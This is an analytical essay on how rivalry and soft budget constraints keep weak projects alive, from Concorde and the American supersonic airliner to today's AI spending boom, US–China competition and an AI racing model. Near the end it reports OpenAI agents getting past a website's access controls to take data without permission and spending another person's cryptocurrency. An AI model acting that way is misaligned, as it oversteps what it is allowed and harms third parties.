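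Whether an agency should rescue a weak project also depends on what else it could fund. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Berglof and Roland in which a bank drops weak projects because new ones are better. In the example, 10 spent on a fresh proposal of the original quality returns 18 on average, against 11 for a rescue, so an agency with a limited budget and a queue of such proposals should stop the weak project even if it fears the rival. This may partly explain why fear of Japan did not save DARPA's land vehicle. Funders are most tempted to rescue weak projects when they have more money than good ideas, and alarm about a foreign competitor can quickly put them in that position.

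Maskin acknowledges that these models assume, without explaining why, that a funder cannot build a reputation for toughness. An agency that awards grants every year could presumably build one by publicly stopping a few projects.

### Choosing in advance

Dewatripont and Maskin's borrowers know from the start how good their projects are, but in research often nobody does. Qian and Xu (1998) studied that case in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*. The best way to choose projects is then to start many and stop the bad ones. A funder who cannot stop projects has to choose before they begin, by consulting experts and holding committee meetings. Committees delay research and reject some promising ideas.

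If the invented agency sets up a committee to screen its 6 good and 14 weak proposals, and the committee rejects every weak one but also 2 of the good ones, the 4 remaining projects earn 80. The strict agency earned the same amount without a committee, by starting all 20 projects and stopping the weak ones. Real committees do worse than this one, and they cost money and time.

The damage should be greatest where experts know least at the start. Qian and Xu use this to explain why centrally planned economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace, where people understood the physics before the engineering began. AI has been more like computers. Around 1980, a committee of AI textbook authors would probably have refused to fund neural networks.

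*Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures* applies the theory to drug companies. It argues that a large firm can commit itself to dropping bad projects by sharing them with independent partners. It also finds that companies with more research alliances had more new types of drug approved between 1998 and 2018. This fits the theory but only weakly supports it, because a firm with promising drugs will find partners more easily, whether or not those partners help it drop bad projects.

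### What rivalry adds

Rivalry can also change a programme's goal from building a useful machine to having whatever the other side has. The only evidence that then counts against the programme is the rival giving up. Suppose each of two countries would lose 10 by continuing, 15 if it stopped while the other went on, and nothing if both stopped. Each will continue as long as the other does, so both will lose 10. Neither government has misjudged its own position, and no test of either machine would change its decision.

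Secrecy can also keep a failing programme alive. A state that hides its results from a competitor usually hides them from its own legislators and outside experts too, so the people who know about the failure are mostly those who run the project or answer for it. Anthropic withheld METR's evidence for a similar reason, although that evidence showed success.

The last difficulty is that stopping a project exposes officials to more blame than continuing it. An official who stops one has to explain the wasted money, the lost jobs and perhaps a rival's triumph all at once, while one who continues may have moved to another post before the failure becomes obvious. In the invented example, the state loses 4 by finishing a weak project, but an official who would be blamed for writing off the first 10 may prefer that loss, particularly since the money is not their own. Rivalry adds to the blame for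 stopping, because critics can describe a cancellation as a surrender.

### When rivalry corrects mistakes

Rivalry can also expose mistakes. If each attempt at an approach has a one in five chance of working, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 67 per cent of the time. Competing governments will pay for attempts that a single planner would cancel as duplication. Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, argued that the benefit of comparing projects and dropping the losers may outweigh the cost of duplication. The advantage shrinks if rivals copy each other, because five teams using the same method may all fail for the same reason.

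Countries can also learn from a competitor's results at little expense. When one country succeeds, the others learn that the goal is achievable, and when it fails after a serious attempt, they learn from that too. Foreign competition can also be a harder test than a domestic review. A ministry can lower the standard for its own project, as DARPA could when it chose its own demonstrations, but it cannot make foreign customers buy an inferior product.

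Funding slow projects can be worthwhile even if some bad ones get finished too. Dewatripont and Maskin also warn that lenders who always stop slow projects will discourage good ones that take a long time to pay off. Suppose each of the six good teams could choose a more ambitious project that needs two payments of 10 and returns 70, but looks the same as a weak project halfway through. The teams will not risk it under a strict agency, but all six will choose it under a patient one. Even if the patient agency also finishes 14 weak projects, it spends 400 and gets back 504. Its profit of 104 is higher than the strict agency's 80, without counting any strategic value.

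Whether rivalry is harmful depends on how many slow projects are ambitious rather than merely weak, and on how dangerous falling behind would be. Nobody knows either at the beginning. If the danger is large, a government that keeps funding slow projects is making a reasonable bet. But few claims of danger are as easy to check as the need for translations was for ALPAC, and a government that wants to continue has little reason to check them.

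### The supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, and Britain and France in partnership all tried to build a supersonic airliner. Rivalry was the main selling point in America. Supporters told the public that winning would bring as many as 50,000 jobs and losing would send a fortune in airline money abroad, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. The British and French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 were ahead, so the Americans planned a larger, faster aircraft. According to HistoryLink, airlines had ordered 122 of Boeing's aircraft, but its first design, with wings that swung back in flight, proved too heavy and complex.

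President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner in 1963, and by 1971 it had spent nearly a billion dollars, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*. In December 1970 the Senate rejected money that the House had approved. Before the deciding vote the following March, President Nixon telephoned a wavering senator to plead for the aircraft, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. Business and labour supporters had spent $350,000 on advertising, according to a newspaper report of the time in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The Senate voted against the project by 51 to 46. When the administration tried to revive it in May, the Senate voted against it again, by 58 to 37, according to The Press's *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). The Senate then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested.

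British ministers had doubts about Concorde much earlier. In June 1964 officials told the prime minister in a secret paper that there were "always doubts about this project, as regards both cost and utility". The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home on Concorde* (1964) show that they expected it to cost nearly as much as two Channel Tunnels and to leave the state airline with an uneconomic aircraft. A new Labour government tried to cancel the project that autumn, but found that the 1962 agreement with France had the force of a treaty. Its advisers argued that leaving would probably cost more than staying, according to *A Treaty too Far?*, a study of the project's first years.

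The Concorde treaty committed Britain and France to share the work, the spending and the proceeds equally (text in Heritage Concorde, *1962 Concorde Treaty*). It made no provision for indemnities if one side withdrew, as the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told the House of Commons in November 1964 (Hansard, 1964). If Britain withdrew, France might sue, and nobody knew how much the International Court might award. A known penalty might have been easier to deal with, because ministers could have compared it with the cost of finishing the aircraft.

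Doubts about Concorde continued in private. When the prototype was rolled out in Toulouse in December 1967, no airline had committed to buying the aircraft. The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* describes how Benn, the minister responsible, warned the cabinet of a looming financial disaster while championing Concorde in public. The cabinet favoured immediate withdrawal but thought the treaty ruled it out. Concorde first flew in 1969, and two weeks later the attorney general advised ministers on their chances of cancelling Britain's share. According to FlightGlobal's *How Concorde's flight impeded UK axe*, the flight itself had become an important factor. The cabinet knew how bad things were, but secrecy kept the public from hearing Benn's real opinion.

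Rivalry cannot explain why only the American project stopped, because the Americans were just as worried about losing the race, and were behind. A better explanation is that the American project was easier to stop. The House, the Senate and the president normally all had to agree before it could have more money, so any one of them could threaten it, and the Senate did. In London continuing was the default. The cabinet could leave only if it had France's consent or was willing to face a lawsuit.

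Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money among several funders, but this makes a failing project easier to stop only if each funder is free to refuse more money. Britain and France funded the project together, but they had promised each other not to refuse.

The years after 1971 are further evidence against rivalry as the explanation for Concorde's survival. With the American aircraft gone, fear of losing to it could no longer justify the spending. Britain and France went through another crisis over Concorde in 1974, which Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* traces to the same partnership, but the aircraft still entered service in 1976. A supporter of the rivalry explanation could reply that the American exit made Concorde more attractive by leaving it alone in the Western market. But the New Zealand report argued in March 1971 that the American decision cast serious doubt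 on the future of any supersonic airliner, since the likely customers were airlines crossing the Atlantic.

Rivalry may have done its harm earlier, when Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty partly to take the lead in air travel and so gave up the power to back out. But the comparison involves only two projects, and the Senate would have kept the American one alive in March 1971 if three opponents had changed sides. Concorde had also already flown, unlike the American aircraft.

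The American decision to stop looks right in hindsight. Concorde never came close to paying for itself, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*, which nevertheless suggests that the prestige may have been worth the cost to both countries. That is hard to check because nobody set a value on prestige in advance. The Soviet Union, which wanted a showy first for its international image, did worse and had to ground the Tu-144 after a fatal emergency landing. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* gives the Americans little credit for good judgement, arguing that they escaped a commercial disaster because they made several major mistakes in running the race. If Boeing's first design had worked, Congress might have had to decide about a finished aircraft instead of a plan. America did learn from the rivalry, however, because it could see what happened to the competitors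 that carried on.

### What cuts remove

A funder who examines projects one by one mainly stops weak ones, as the case for strict funding assumes, but a funding bust is much less selective. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied large, temporary cuts in federal money for narrow fields of research. They linked the grants of individual researchers at 22 American universities to their patents, publications and later careers, and compared outcomes before and after a cut. After a cut, researchers published less and were less likely to start high-technology companies, but they patented more. The lost publications tended to be of above-average quality.

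The increase in patents makes sense if companies replaced some of the lost grants. *The Color of Money*, by the same economists, found that private funding rose to offset a fall in the federal share, and that private funders want to own the results. So the cuts favoured work that somebody else would pay for rather than better research, much as the Mansfield Amendment had favoured work with a military use. The study deliberately looked at cuts that had little to do with how well a field was performing, so it cannot show what happens when a funder cuts because of poor results. But many busts also have little to do with performance, including the American budget cuts of 1986.

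Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, compared start-ups that first received venture capital in hot markets, when investors were funding many companies, with those that first received it in quieter times. The hot-market companies were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which were cited more often. The pattern was strongest for the most experienced investors, which counts against the idea that hot markets simply attract foolish investors.

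Rhodes-Kropf explained to MIT Sloan that in hot times everything that would have received money anyway still does, "plus new, more radical things". The two economists believe the extra capital itself causes part of the shift, because it makes experiments cheaper for early investors. If so, a bust would remove some of the most original companies along with the worst. The comparison of successful companies can mislead, because if more of the weak companies fail in one group, its survivors will look better. It also does not show that the extra successes were worth more than the extra bankruptcies cost.

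These investors let their companies fail, and more often than usual, so they were not running a soft budget. A government that responded to a rival by starting many projects and closing the ones that disappointed would be doing something similar. If it instead started a few large projects and was unwilling to close any, it would repeat the invented agency's mistake and have fewer successes to pay for its failures.

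## Does rivalry between the United States and China protect today's AI spending from a bust?

In the 1980s an official in Washington could end an AI project by cutting it from the budget. Companies now supply most of the money and do not need Congress to approve it each year. Rivalry with China could still protect the spending, but less directly. Investors might keep paying because they expect the government to rescue the companies, or the government might pay after investors pull out.

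### Who pays now

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly data centres for AI and the chips inside them. That is nearly three times as much as two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Between July and September they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). All four have raised their spending plans since January.

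| Company | Plan for 2026 in January ($ billion) | Plan in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing in ten years. These companies spend that much in half a day, or in about a day and a half when adjusted for inflation.

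AI funding has changed more in scale than in its balance of public and private money. In 1985, investors put about $1 billion into expert systems, while Strategic Computing received $68.2 million. But governments paid for much of the research behind those systems, so laboratories could continue after customers stopped buying. Today the same companies do the research and sell the results, so a market collapse would directly affect their laboratories.

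Until recently the big companies could pay for their AI spending out of profits. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, has gone from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Much of the new borrowing does not appear on balance sheets as debt, because a company can sign a long lease on a data centre that somebody else borrows to build. Ruchir Sharma, chair of Rockefeller International, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that leases and other hidden debts could add about $3 trillion over the next decade.

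Start-ups rely on venture capital. AI companies took more than 80 per cent of the world's venture money in the first half of 2026, according to the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison in an August *Foreign Policy* article on America's bet on AI.

Suppliers have begun to finance their own customers too. According to Cytera's *The AI Financial Fault Line* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026), Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, and OpenAI agreed to buy Nvidia's chips. The guarantee reduces the lenders' risk, but if OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would have to pay instead, probably just as its other customers were cutting their orders.

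By comparison, the government buys very little directly from the developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At their full value, the four contracts together would equal less than ten hours of the big companies' capital spending.

### How the money could stop

Sharma accepts that AI is as important as its supporters think, but he still expects a crash because, in his account, the great inventions of the past two centuries all produced bubbles. He checks prices, ownership, investment and debt for excess and finds it in all four.

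Sharma expects the trigger to come from the bond market. In *Why America's debt binge is starting to matter* (Sharma, 2026), he argued that the boom could fail if long-term interest rates rose decisively above 5 per cent. The ten-year Treasury yield was then about 4.8 per cent. According to a summary by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, he reasoned that the builders need outside money because AI applications bring in perhaps $200 billion a year, while spending on data centres and other infrastructure exceeds $1 trillion. If investors could earn over 5 per cent by lending to the government, they would demand higher returns from AI companies or refuse to lend to them.

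Some analysts reply that the ten-year Treasury yield stayed above 5 per cent throughout the 1990s while shares did well. Sharma answers that the country owed far less then, and that the decade ended with the government in surplus. AI borrowing may also be pushing yields up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a discussion from August, treats it as one reason Treasury yields are so high. Either way, the companies and the government are competing for the same lenders. A rescue would require the government to borrow more, which could further raise the interest rates that had caused the trouble.

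The ratio of share prices to profits is more reassuring. By March 2026 the ratio for the big technology companies had fallen to its lowest since the pandemic, and its peak had been far below the dot-com level, according to an analyst cited by Fortune (2026). This looks like the slow deflation that Senator described, with profits catching up with expectations.

But the boom itself produces some of those profits. Suppose a cloud company pays $100 for chips that cost $30 to make. The chipmaker reports the full $70 profit this year. The cloud company spreads the cost over five years, so its profit falls by only $20 this year. Together they report $50 more profit than they would have without the sale, even if nobody has yet paid to use the chips. If the cloud company then stops buying, the chipmaker's $70 disappears and the $20 charge continues for four more years. Shares that look reasonably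 priced relative to profits during a boom can therefore look expensive soon after it ends.

Sharma makes a similar point about the government. When the state spends more than it collects in taxes, others receive the difference as income, and much of it reaches companies. The deficit is above 6 per cent of national output, and he calculates that it supports more than half of American corporate profits. That support doesn't depend on China, so it would probably survive a change in relations with Beijing.

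Allison reports that in Bank of America's July survey, 45 per cent of fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets, up from 28 per cent in June. Most had not sold. A fund manager who expects a crash but does not know when it will come may lose clients by selling early.

### What Washington could do

American officials talk about AI as a race the country has to win. In a discussion published by Brookings, the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, says that "the U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." The host, Ryan Hass, says the administration uses this language to explain its push for more energy and less regulation. The policies that could cushion a fall in AI spending are at very different stages.

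| Channel | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | In use | Up to $200 million each for four developers, July 2025 |
| Loans for electricity supply | In use | $1 billion from the Energy Department in November 2025 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft will buy |
| Federal shareholding in a chipmaker | In use | About 10 per cent of Intel, bought for $8.9 billion in August 2025 |
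| Loans, grants and guarantees for data centres | Authorised | An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to offer support to large projects |
| Federal land and faster permits | Authorised | The same order, and four Energy Department sites chosen that month |
| Federal guarantees for AI developers' borrowing | Proposed, then disowned | OpenAI, November 2025 |
| Federal shareholding in AI developers | Proposed | President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman all support some version |

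If a bust made the four big companies cut their capital spending by a quarter, about $180 billion a year would disappear. The Intel purchase and the four defence contracts together come to less than $10 billion, spread over several years. The Pentagon could buy much more, and Transformer describes an influential report that called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. But a five-fold increase from contracts of this size would replace only a small part of the lost spending.

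Permits and land help companies build faster, but they do not help a company that has too few customers for what it has already built. They also do little about local opposition. New York's governor has imposed a one-year ban on new AI data centres, and Allison cites polling in which 70 per cent of Americans oppose having one in their own community.

The largest support for AI spending may come through the tax system. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of new equipment from taxable profits in the year they buy it. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of chips saves $21 billion of tax in the first year, instead of waiting several years for most of that saving. But Congress gave this deduction to every industry, and the support shrinks in a crash because a company without profits has no tax to save.

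Intel is the clearest case of a rescue connected to rivalry, since it is the only large American company that makes advanced chips in its own factories. It lost almost $19 billion in 2024. The government paid for its Intel shares with grants and defence programme money it had already promised, so Intel got less new money than the headlines suggested. The deal changed the government's incentives more than it changed Intel's funding. When the government gave grants, it could abandon a failing factory and lose only what it had paid out. As a shareholder, it also loses when the rest of the company's value falls, so officials have another reason to pay a second time, the problem that Dewatripont and Maskin described. Government stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI would create the same incentive and cost much more.

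### The backstop that nobody wanted

A *backstop* is a stated or expected promise that the government will cover losses if private finance fails. On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for one from the federal government. Lenders are wary of accepting chips as collateral because nobody knows how quickly the chips will lose value. A federal guarantee would let the company borrow more against its chips at a lower interest rate.

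Within hours she took it back, writing that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." His reason was that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and if one failed, the others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

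Nine days before Friar spoke, however, OpenAI had asked the White House in a letter to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer loans and guarantees to manufacturers of chips and grid equipment. Altman distinguished this from a guarantee for his own company. The two do differ, because the factories would serve every developer, but OpenAI would still benefit from cheaper supplies.

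Sacks's reasoning holds for the failure of one company. But a jump in interest rates or a fall in demand would hit all five developers, and they could not take over a failed rival's customers and staff if they were short of money themselves. Sacks has also left his post, and his successors are free to take a different view.

OpenAI has since got a guarantee from Nvidia instead. This keeps taxpayers out of the arrangement for now, but it puts a lot of risk on a company with no close American substitute. The Economist, as Cytera notes, has called Nvidia the central bank of AI. A government that could comfortably let OpenAI fail might find it much harder to refuse Nvidia help if the company had to pay out on guarantees while its sales collapsed, so denying OpenAI a small backstop may have made a large one for Nvidia more likely.

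Matthew Sherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, sees signs of a speculative bubble. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, he urges policymakers to prepare now to resist the demands for rescue that would follow its collapse. The theory of the soft budget constraint supports preparing early, since a refusal that comes only after a crash is hard to believe.

The best argument against Sherer is that in a bust the country would lose an industry on which its security depends. But if a data centre's owner goes bankrupt, the building and the chips remain, and somebody else can buy them cheaply and keep running them. A government worried about China could lend money to keep the machines going and still let the shareholders lose everything. However, AI chips age much faster than railways or telephone cables, so a year of legal argument might destroy much of their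 value. Researchers would also leave, perhaps for other countries. The government could write a plan for a quick bankruptcy in advance, which would do more for national security than rescuing the existing owners.

### Would a bust hand the race to China?

Allison believes that the United States has bet everything on beating China. By his count, AI companies made up more than 40 per cent of the American stock market's value even before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and data centres made up half of all business investment. Companies are chasing the largest fortunes in history, officials hope that faster growth will make the public debt bearable, and strategists believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will have a permanent advantage. Allison asks whether a prudent trustee would put so much into one industry. CFIR, a Greek foreign policy institute,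 quotes his phrase "cosmic bet" and contrasts the American approach with that of China, which has spread its money over several technologies.

In Allison's account, rivalry encouraged the United States' exposure to AI and offers no protection from the consequences of a bust. He thinks a crash could be worse than those of 2000 and 2008, disrupt the defence budget and damage the world's confidence in American power. He is persuasive about how much the country could lose, but less so about how likely that is, because most of his evidence concerns prices and very little concerns what AI models can do. The models have become much more capable since he wrote.

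The same objection applies to Chatham House, which warned in December 2025 that a bust could help China, partly because it thought language models were reaching a plateau. The time horizons that METR measures have since grown about fivefold. By August 2026, in *Is the AI boom about to bust?* (2026), Chatham House was asking the better question of whether $2.6 trillion of spending on AI, data centres and advanced chips could pay for itself.

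Chatham House expected struggling American companies to leave poorer countries to cheap Chinese models. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council predicted in *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that a crash would weaken American policy towards China. Chipmakers with unsold stock would lobby to sell it to China, and a government in a recession might offer concessions on Taiwan in return for trade. He asked Congress to set minimum export controls in law before that happened.

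Both of these things have partly happened without a crash. Webster's article appeared on 28 November 2025, and by mid-December President Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has over nine times the performance that the export rules then allowed. Allison reports that Chinese models now process nearly two-thirds of the world's tokens, the fragments of text developers use to measure usage. Commercial pressure was enough to make officials open the Chinese market to one of the best American chips in the middle of a boom. They would not have done so if rivalry were as powerful in Washington as talk of a race suggests.

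Chinese companies' share of use is also a poor guide to their income. If they handled two out of every three tokens but charged a hundredth of the American price, they would collect about 2 per cent of the revenue. That would not fund their research for long, so they would need money from elsewhere.

### Does state money stop in China?

Cytera describes how China finances AI through state investment funds, state banks, local governments and subsidised computing. He expects this system to do better in a long slump, when private lenders in the West might want their money back at once. State banks can refinance weak projects and officials can direct orders to domestic suppliers, so engineers keep learning while their competitors pause. He concedes that China would waste more money and that its local governments are already deep in debt.

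ORF Middle East goes further, arguing that the best way to manage a bubble is to keep it going with more capital until the economy catches up, and that China does this. This assumes the economy will catch up, and if it doesn't, the extra capital only makes the eventual loss larger.

So far the Chinese sums are modest by American standards. The third phase of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest over many years, less than the four American companies spend in a month. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent spent about a tenth as much on AI in 2025 as the big American companies, according to Allison. His comparison leaves out the state's own spending and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's largest buyers of computing, so the real gap is smaller.

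Allison thinks China has chosen this restraint. It has huge sovereign wealth funds and a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion, and its AI Plus programme aims to put existing AI to work throughout the economy. He sees no evidence of a secret Chinese Manhattan Project. Webster thinks American export controls partly force the restraint on China by limiting the chips its companies can buy, and that with enough chips it might sprint for general intelligence too. The two explanations are hard to separate while the controls last, but if Chinese companies responded to sales of the H200 chip with much larger plans, that might support Webster's explanation.

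Chinese leaders have publicly warned against overbuilding. In July 2025 People's Daily reported that Xi Jinping had asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. That August an official from the state planning agency promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI, and in November the agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, which more than 150 Chinese companies were making. These warnings came without a market collapse or pressure from an opposition party. But provincial officials had strong reasons to ignore them, because they compete with each other for growth and promotion.

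Individual projects do fail. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip venture backed by a district government, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on a factory for advanced chips. It ran out of money in 2020. The district took it over and dismissed the remaining staff the next year, before it had sold any chips. Tsinghua Unigroup, a much larger state-linked chip company, defaulted on its bonds in November 2020 and entered court-led restructuring. Its chairman lost the company and later received a suspended death sentence for corruption. State-backed buyers put in about 60 billion yuan, and the group's memory-chip maker, YMTC, kept operating.

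So China does cut off state money, but usually only for particular ventures and managers. The goal of making advanced chips at home survived both failures, and the government raised its largest chip fund four years later. This persistence is easier to defend for chips than for AI research. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea already make advanced chips, so the main uncertainty is which Chinese company will manage it, and closing the worst ones helps to find out. Nobody knows yet which methods will produce the best AI, so a state that picked one and kept funding it could go wrong for years, as Qian and Xu's theory suggests.

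American export controls also make results harder to judge. A chip that would lose to Nvidia's in an open market can sell well in China if customers have no alternative, so its makers learn little from customers about how far behind they are.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

Rivalry can also lead investors to decide that they have paid too much. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company founded by a Chinese hedge fund manager, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that could reason through problems almost as well as the best American models. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, more than any American company had ever lost in a day.

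Investors were reacting to DeepSeek's report that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million, on roughly two thousand chips. The American plans for enormous data centres would have looked foolish if that had been the full cost, but DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that the figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the chips. The correct lesson was that the cost of a given level of performance was falling quickly, which American researchers already knew.

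Nvidia's shares took about five months to recover, reaching a new high by June 2025, and in October the company was worth $5 trillion. Investors who bought the shares back argued that cheaper AI would be used more and so require more chips, and so far demand for chips has risen as they predicted. In the autumn of 2026 Microsoft's cloud revenue was growing by 48 per cent a year, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." It is not yet clear whether the revenue will cover the cost of the investment.

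DeepSeek's success first alarmed the market because it suggested that American AI spending might be excessive, but politicians treated it as a reason to spend more. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, and the companies went on to raise their spending. Officials can easily do this with any result, citing a weak rival as proof that American policy is working and a strong one as proof that the country must try harder.

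DeepSeek's more lasting effect was on prices. In the summer of 2026 it upgraded its V4 model, which Allison says can match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on complex programming. For the same amount of output, Anthropic charged $25 and DeepSeek about 28 cents. Shortly before, OpenAI had cut the price of its fastest model for heavy work by 80 per cent, three weeks after releasing it. A company that cuts a price by 80 per cent has to sell five times as much to earn the same revenue. Lenders who assumed stable prices when they financed a data centre should worry more about such cuts than about a one-day fall in Nvidia's share price, and American officials cannot prevent the cuts by promising not to lose a race. Competition between the American laboratories would have brought some of them anyway.

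Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion in market value in one day in October 2026. Its shares fell almost 13 per cent, their worst day ever. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its total revenue and profits fell short of forecasts and its search business was slowing. Google left its spending plan for the year unchanged from July. Two of the largest one-day losses in stock market history, less than two years apart, had no visible effect on how much the companies planned to build.

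### What Anthropic's shareholders can do

If falling share prices do not restrain Anthropic, its public shareholders will have almost no chance to do so with their votes under the structure described in its filing. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* explains how voting would work. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

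The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they would keep all their votes after doing so. The pledge is generous, but it weakens an ordinary check on people who control a company, since they would lose less of their own money by wasting the company's. If the founders together owned 10 per cent of the company, they would keep 2 per cent of its value after the gifts and still decide most questions. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it.

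Voting rights seem to explain little about which companies spend the most. Amazon, the biggest spender, gives every share one vote, while Meta, whose founder controls most of the votes, spends less. Amazon's free cash flow fell by $57 billion in a year while its planned spending for 2026 rose by $20 billion. Its shareholders either approve of the spending or have found no practical way to stop it.

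A listing has two other effects on Anthropic. First, a company that misleads the buyers of its shares can face lawsuits and regulatory action, so statements in a filing carry more weight than those in a blog post. Anthropic's November statement about its research threshold came in an amended version of this filing. Second, the company's valuation determines how much of itself it must sell to raise money. If investors value it at $1 trillion, it can raise $20 billion by selling about 2 per cent. At $250 billion, it would have to sell about 8 per cent. The founders would keep their votes in both cases, but at the lower valuation the other owners would give up four times as much of the company to buy the same chips.

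That pressure matters most to a company that spends more than it earns, as OpenAI did in late 2025. Webster reported then that it had promised $1.4 trillion of spending on annual revenue of about $13 billion. Such a company must repeatedly persuade lenders and buyers of new shares to fund it, and they can refuse without winning a vote. They are less likely to refuse if they think Nvidia or, failing that, the government will cover the loss.

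## What does rivalry do to the correction of safety failures?

Lenders and investors turn a company away when they doubt that customers will pay, so they have little reason to notice a safety failure like the one at OpenAI in June 2026. One of the company's agents was working on a research task when a government statistics website blocked its request for data. The agent got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. More than once, its written reasoning raised the question of whether this was ethical. A second AI model graded the answers and marked some wrong and others right, as Emily Forlini reported for Fortune in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

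The agent was very good at getting data, so nobody had overclaimed. People discover an overclaim when a product does less than its seller promised, but a safety failure can happen while the product works well. A more capable product may even make the failure worse, since a weaker agent would have given up when the website refused it. The harm also tends to fall on people who never bought the product. In the same month, another OpenAI model needed money to finish a test, found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and paid with it. In its written reasoning, the model described the funds as "effectively abandoned". Unlike the buyers of expert-system shells, the wallet's owner could not protest by cancelling a subscription.

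Correcting such failures is therefore up to the developers, their staff, outside researchers and governments. Rivalry could weaken the efforts of all of them, and a simple model describes how it affects the developers.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

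A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it wins one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely by *d* to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

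*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

When µ is 1, two fully hostile teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Both would be better off if both took full precautions, but neither gains by being careful alone.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
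|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More hostility makes a disaster more likely, and so, in most cases, do more teams. Surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and if all the teams happen to be weak, the winner will be a reckless one. When every team's capability is public, the leading team bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up. With full hostility and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because any more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake. In the last row of the table, where skill matters less and hostility is moderate, public knowledge is instead safer than private knowledge.

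On this reasoning, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that hostile teams might do well to keep what they know secret, though they add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Anthropic's reason for withholding METR's evidence, that releasing it could accelerate other developers, fits the model closely.

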